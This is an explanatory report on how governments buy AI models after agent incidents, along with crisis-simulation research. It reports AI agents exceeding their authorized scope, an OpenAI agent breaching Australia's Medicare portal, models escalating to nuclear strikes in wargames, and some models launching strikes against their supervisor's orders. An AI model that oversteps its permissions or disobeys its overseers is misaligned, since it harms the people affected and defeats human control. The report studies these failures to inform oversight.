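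CAISI then announced that it would evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, alongside its existing work with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The White House told CAISI to delete the announcement and stop communicating with the public. A CNN report carried by KEYT describes a dispute over who should be in charge. Some officials preferred to send the testing through the NSA, which also wanted to use this kind of model.

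Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, explains that an executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release and let the NSA decide which models qualify. A memorandum of June 6 told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and required reliability testing. The memorandum also lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. Klare connects that power to the Anthropic dispute, so the power is better evidence that officials wanted compliant vendors than that they wanted more restrained agents.

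After the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let officials order a company to shut down a model that endangered lives or the economy. On August 4, White House officials met with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss the review process, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

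The officials wanted developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, Semafor reported. They shared the details of the framework only with the participating companies, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Semafor's commentator thought the secrecy was less sinister than it looked, because little of the framework existed yet.

This kind of review determines whether a model is ready for release, but doesn't help an agency choose between models that pass. It might even speed up government purchases. If officials see a model a month early and share what they learn with the people who approve it for secure networks, the Pentagon could more easily meet its target of deploying new models within 30 days of release.

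Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the companies were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing. This suggests they thought their government business was at risk, but it doesn't show that any agency had threatened to stop buying.

On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Good audits could help agencies judge how reliably a developer's models behave. But all four of the Pentagon's prototype suppliers signed, so a signature alone doesn't help an agency choose among them.

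### Australia's response

Australia was already moving carefully before it learned of the breach. According to the Department of Finance, the government planned to expand its own GovAI Chat to as many as 20,000 public servants from July 2026 if an independent assessment found the platform ready. It had also commissioned a study of the risks that arise when different organizations' agents interact, as GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) reported in August.

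OpenAI reported the breach on September 10 by emailing an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent. The government then began a forensic investigation and a rapid review of how it handles such cases, and the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform. OpenAI apologized and announced an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

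On November 10 the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a new AI safety regulator, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reported, and will consider the following measures:

- Developers might have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents within a set time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).
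- They might also have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation of their models and publish their safety frameworks, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which summarizes a Guardian report.
- A new criminal offence might cover developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

Australia's AI review recommendations are less settled than some headlines suggested. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations create no new duty and set no start date for reporting. The government hopes to introduce legislation in 2027.

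These measures would make developers responsible for what their agents do, whoever the victim is, which suits the Medicare case better than a change in procurement would. They could still affect what Australian agencies buy, because independent evaluations would help those agencies see which AI agents stay within their instructions. Defence Minister Richard Marles said Australia could not "run away from" the technology and had to engage with frontier companies, so he was evidently not recommending that the government switch to weaker models.

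### What OpenAI's pauses changed for buyers

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and in September it paused training of its latest models after further incidents. Pausing training can delay the next model but doesn't take existing ones off sale. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil on August 31, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced the first pause.

The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra affected agencies more directly, because a public release would normally have opened the way for them to buy it. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

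OpenAI gave up a newer model over predictability, to its own disadvantage. Agencies never had the chance to decide on the model themselves, so we can't tell whether they would have been as cautious. The original Astra had stayed within its scope in OpenAI's tests, but an agency can't assume that each new model will be more restrained than the last. It would need to see the results for the version it is buying.

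### What agencies bought afterwards

US agencies continued to add products from the developers involved. The Pentagon made ChatGPT available on GenAI.mil after the Hugging Face incident. In late November, the General Services Administration (GSA) was still offering discounts on ChatGPT and Claude, though each agency decides how much to use them.

GSA's October contract clause lets agencies suspend a model and requires vendors to report weakened guardrails, which gives agencies some of the protection they might want after the break-ins. GSA had circulated a draft months before the Hugging Face incident, so the break-ins can't be why it started writing the clause, though they may have influenced the final wording.

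Army Cyber Command is the clearest example of continued caution about autonomy. In October, after the break-ins, its commander still planned to give agents more freedom as they proved reliable. He wanted dependable agents but did not ask for less capable ones.

Other agencies may have reduced permissions or changed contract terms without announcing it. The Pentagon redacted oversight terms from OpenAI's February amendment, and any stricter ones it wrote after July may also be secret.

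## Buyers who accepted less capable models

Governments have sometimes used weaker models than the best on the market, and officials have mostly cited concerns about data leaks, national control or cost. These cases are the strongest evidence that governments don't always buy the most capable model. But a buyer with those concerns accepts a weaker model as a trade-off, and may still want it to work as an agent.

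### The Pentagon's cautious period

Under Hegseth, the Pentagon complains about models that are months old, but it first responded to ChatGPT by studying the risks. In August 2023 the deputy secretary of defense set up Task Force Lima, which spent 12 months examining hundreds of tasks that generative AI might help with. It sorted them into 15 areas, from command and control to financial management, according to DefenseScoop.

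CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) lists hallucinations, security weaknesses, a lack of explainability and limited testing methods among generative AI's problems. It advises leaders to deploy the technology only "in situations for which it is well suited". This advice concerns where to use AI, not how capable the model should be. CDAO also recommended ensuring that the department could license frontier models, and it did not suggest that a weaker model would be safer.

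CDAO closed the task force on December 11, 2024, a few months early. The office replaced the task force with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, with $100 million in seed funding to speed up adoption, Breaking Defense reported.

### NIPRGPT and its replacement

The Air Force's research laboratory launched NIPRGPT, a relatively conservative chatbot for the military's unclassified network, in June 2024. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, leaders wanted troops to have an approved tool so that they wouldn't put sensitive data into unauthorized ones.

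NIPRGPT used retrieval, meaning it found relevant passages in a set of documents and gave them to the model with the user's question. It had approval for IL5 data and couldn't reach systems outside its authorized boundary, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025). The FAQ describes language models as "assistive tools and not authoritative sources" and makes users responsible for checking the answers.

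These limits applied to the system around the model, and the model itself may not have been weak. NIPRGPT ran customized versions of publicly available models, reportedly including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The Air Force never named the models, so we can't tell how far NIPRGPT was behind the commercial products of the time.

More than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force tried the NIPRGPT chatbot within three months, and 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it by the end, though they had few approved alternatives. The Army had its own tool, CamoGPT, and blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025 over concerns about cybersecurity and data governance. Some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting money by building a chatbot instead of buying one.

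The Air Force shut down NIPRGPT on December 31, 2025, three weeks after the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil. DefenseScoop reported that users lost their chat histories and workspaces, and that the Air Force gave them no tool to export their work. If the department had valued continuity, it would probably have run the two systems side by side for longer.

The Pentagon also wanted more autonomy from the replacement. In its launch announcement, quoted by Defense and Munitions, it promised that GenAI.mil would "empower intelligent agentic workflows". The agents users later built there were more limited than this suggests.

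### Open-weight models and national suppliers

#### Llama and Nemotron

In November 2024 Meta opened Llama, its family of open-weight models, to American defense agencies and their contractors. That month Scale AI, a defense supplier, announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 further trained on military doctrine and the laws of war. OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, two months earlier, so Defense Llama was already behind the frontier on difficult reasoning.

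Llama 3's open weights let a contractor adapt the model and run it on a government network without relying on Meta's servers. Llama 3 also predates the very large reinforcement learning (RL) runs behind current reasoning models, so Defense Llama is one of the closest things to a low-RL product in military use. But Scale promoted the model's knowledge of military subjects, not its training method. The Pentagon also wasn't avoiding agents, since in March 2025 it chose Scale to lead Thunderforge, a project to bring AI agents into military planning.

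Nemotron, a family of open-weight models that Nvidia markets for building agents, appeals to the Pentagon for similar reasons. Nvidia was one of the companies in the May 2026 agreements. A supplier can't switch off an open-weight model that the buyer runs itself, which suits a department wary of depending on one vendor. Nemotron is weaker than the best closed models, but its smaller versions need little computing power, which the department is short of.

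Amazon's notice that GPT-5.4 was approved for IL5 data also covered Nemotron, so agencies that use Amazon's government cloud may be able to choose between a stronger and a weaker model there. Data on which jobs they give each model would be much better evidence of their preferences than the agreement with Nvidia.

#### France and Mistral

France has gone furthest in building its military AI around a national supplier. Its defense AI agency, AMIAD, signed a first protocol with the French developer Mistral in March 2025. A three-year framework agreement followed on December 16, 2025, and the armed forces ministry announced it on January 8, 2026, according to Army Recognition. Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* reports that the agreement also covers bodies outside the armed forces, such as the Atomic Energy Commission.

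Mistral was behind the leading American developers when France signed. Its newest large model, Mistral Large 3, did not yet have a reasoning mode, which its main competitors did. The framework covers Mistral's models, software and services generally, so the gap will depend on what the company releases over the three years.

The official reason is national control. In October 2024 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces justified a classified AI supercomputer by saying it would let France process confidential data under its own control. The ministry also built a chatbot for its internal network and adapted it to military vocabulary, as it announced in *Le ministère des Armées se dote d’une plateforme d’IA générative multiservices*. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) also gives "technological independence" as an aim of the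 company's partnership with the ministry.

The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made this concern look reasonable, since a decision in Washington would have cut off a French officer who depended on either model.

France still wants autonomous systems. AMIAD and Mistral are working together on robotics, automation and AI embedded in equipment. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces says that when it announced the first protocol with Mistral, it also started a programme to develop autonomous robots that operate in packs. The ministry did not say that the robots would use Mistral's models, but a buyer that wanted restrained AI would probably not launch such a programme.

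#### Canada and Cohere

Canada's agreement with Cohere, a Toronto developer, is weaker evidence because it was exploratory and was not a military purchase. The government signed a memorandum of understanding in August 2025 to look for uses of the company's models in the public service.

Cohere designs its models for customers who want to run them on their own hardware. Its main model at the time needed only two graphics chips and was less capable than the best American models. When the Canadian government chose Cohere, it wanted to support a domestic AI industry as well as improve its services. Cohere's product for large organizations, North, is a platform for building agents, so the choice doesn't suggest that Canada wanted to avoid agents.

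### Whether any agency asked for a limited model

An agency requesting a conservative tier might ask for a general model that has had no RL, one that can't use tools, or one deliberately made weaker at tasks such as hacking.

The largest buyers' policy documents don't call for less capable models. Task Force Lima wanted access to frontier models. The Air Force restricted what NIPRGPT could connect to, but its FAQ doesn't require a weaker model. Neither Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum nor the General Services Administration's October clause favours less capable models.

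These are general policies. Agencies also issue many separate solicitations, some of them classified, and an individual office could ask for a limited model in one of these without attracting attention. Judging by the policy documents, limited models don't seem to be a priority for the leadership, but there could still be demand for them in lower-level offices.

### The case for purpose-built military models

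Some critics think the military should rely much less on commercial general-purpose models. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue this for intelligence, surveillance and the selection of targets. Their security argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train commercial models on enormous collections of data, which often include personal information about civilians.
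2. By studying a model's answers, an attacker can recover some of this data or train a copy of the model, without ever having access to its weights.
3. The commercial models that underlie military versions are available to the public, so an adversary can study them too.
4. To protect military systems, it may therefore be necessary to insulate them from commercial models.

Khlaaf and colleagues also write that narrow models built for particular military purposes are "more effective at a given task". They cite other research for this claim and don't test it themselves.

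A narrow model is also easier to test. Engineers in safety-critical fields traditionally check a system against a specific, falsifiable claim. If a model only has to find ships in radar images, they can test it on thousands of images and count its mistakes. They can't do this for everything an officer might ask a chatbot.

But a narrow system can still be unreliable. Khlaaf and colleagues themselves cite Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which Israel used in Gaza, as error-prone AI that contributed to many civilian deaths. None of these is a general-purpose model. Errors are easier to measure in a system with a narrow purpose, but someone still has to measure them and act on the results.

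The main counterargument is that general models can do more and improve faster. CDAO concluded in 2024 that the department should use commercial products and save its own research for tasks where those products fall short. It noted that commercial developers were starting to reduce problems such as hallucinations. A staff officer may need to summarize a report, check a regulation and draft an order in one morning. A separate model for each job would need its own development and security approval. Since approval can take months, some of these models might be out of date before anyone could use them.

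A purpose-built model makes sense for a task that many people repeat and that has a clear right answer, such as predicting faults in an aircraft engine. It makes much less sense for the varied office work that people do on GenAI.mil.

An agency persuaded by Khlaaf and colleagues would want a different kind of product, not a conservative tier of general models. A cautious developer might make such a tier by training ChatGPT less, but the weaker model would still contain personal data, and adversaries could still study it.

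### What crisis simulations found

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders or advisers in a crisis. These simulations differ greatly from most government work, but one of them tested a frontier model with and without its later training, a comparison agencies have never been able to make themselves.

#### The GPT-4 base model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model play eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, the models could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list that ranged from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack. Another model summarized the consequences. The researchers did not tell the models they were in a simulation.

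They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, one of which was neutral and started without a conflict. They then gave every action a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, and averaged the totals. The results for the neutral scenario were as follows:

| Model | Nuclear actions | Other violent actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
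| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0.03% | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.20% | 2.58% | 4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 2.00% | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 base model | 7.08% | 5.65% | 19.1 |

The GPT-4 base model chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time in all three scenarios, while the finished GPT-4 never did. The base model once justified an attack by writing "We have it! Let's use it." Unlike the base model, all the other models had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

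GPT-3.5 was also trained with RL from human feedback, but its average escalation score was slightly higher than the base model's. It rarely used nuclear weapons, but it took roughly twice as many actions as the base model, many of them smaller escalations. The training therefore didn't guarantee restraint, though the models that had it used nuclear weapons much less.

The comparison has other limits:

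- The base model also lacked instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow directions. We therefore can't attribute the difference to RL alone.
- The base model could read less text at once, so the researchers left out the history of past actions. Their additional tests suggested that changes of this kind made little difference.
- The researchers gave the nations conflicting goals, which may have encouraged conflict even in the neutral scenario.
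- The models date from 2023, and Rivera and colleagues note that the base model doesn't represent products that companies deploy.

#### How much instructions and settings matter

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Elbaum and Panter, argued that such results had caused too much alarm. They repeated the neutral scenario with a small Mistral model that could follow instructions but, by their account, had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They expected it to escalate quickly.

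Simple changes that any user could make reduced the model's average escalation score. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%. Lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, to almost zero cut the score by 48% and made the results vary much less between runs. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

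Even before these changes, the Mistral model averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per nation per game, compared with about 2.5 for the GPT-4 base model. The two studies used different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the Mistral model rarely took nuclear actions even without RL from human feedback, which suggests that the base model's lack of instruction tuning may explain much of its behaviour.

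Elbaum and Panter tested only one small model. They also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so an agent that did nothing useful could have scored well. Their results still matter to a cautious buyer, because changing an instruction or a setting is much cheaper than ordering a different model.

#### Simulations with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

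In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. It never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, but twice it chose an action so extreme that the simulation's random accidents escalated it to that level.

Payne suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and the threat of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. He had no access to OpenAI's training and tested no base model, so this is only a hypothesis. The scenarios also varied with the deadlines, and some prompts urged the models to seize an opportunity. Even so, an agency that tested GPT-5.2 only in the slower games would have badly misjudged how it behaved in the others.

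Nuclear use was much rarer in an experiment that asked models single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, each in many versions, and ran every version five times. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time but threatened to use them 8% to 22% of the time. Payne's figures are much higher partly because he counted whole games, in which a model had many chances to escalate and an opponent to beat.

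The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a fairly high temperature and shuffled the order of the answers each time, so a buyer could probably get more consistent answers by changing the settings.

Choosing a weaker model wouldn't necessarily make an agency's results more predictable. In the crisis scenarios, Llama 4 Maverick, an older open-weight model, gave identical answers on only 36% of prompts, compared with 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model. Despite its consistency, Gemini was the most likely to choose nuclear use, at 1.9%, though it was also the most likely to choose no escalation. The researchers say their results don't show that any model is fit for nuclear decisions.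 Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, took part in the study.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with business students who had done the same crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Both groups chose more severe actions in the second round. The increase in severity was statistically strongest for Mistral 3, so a government that chooses Mistral for national control shouldn't assume it is also getting a more restrained adviser.

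Better reasoning doesn't seem to reduce catastrophic choices either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found no such reduction across 12 models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

#### Why less reinforcement learning need not mean more caution

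A base model only continues text, so it may write a nuclear attack as a plausible next event after a tense account of a crisis. Removing all later training also removes much of the restraint a cautious buyer wants.

The buyer's main concern may be RL on tasks such as programming, which can teach a model to take shortcuts. An agency might reasonably want less of that training but still want plenty of RL from human feedback. A model trained this way would follow instructions and decline reckless requests, but would have had less practice at working around obstacles.

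None of these crisis simulations tests that combination. To test it properly, researchers would train several versions of one base model with the same instruction tuning and human feedback, varying only the amount of RL on tasks. They would then give the versions the same realistic work and record how often each finished the job and how often it exceeded its permissions. A developer could run this test, but an agency that can buy only finished models couldn't.
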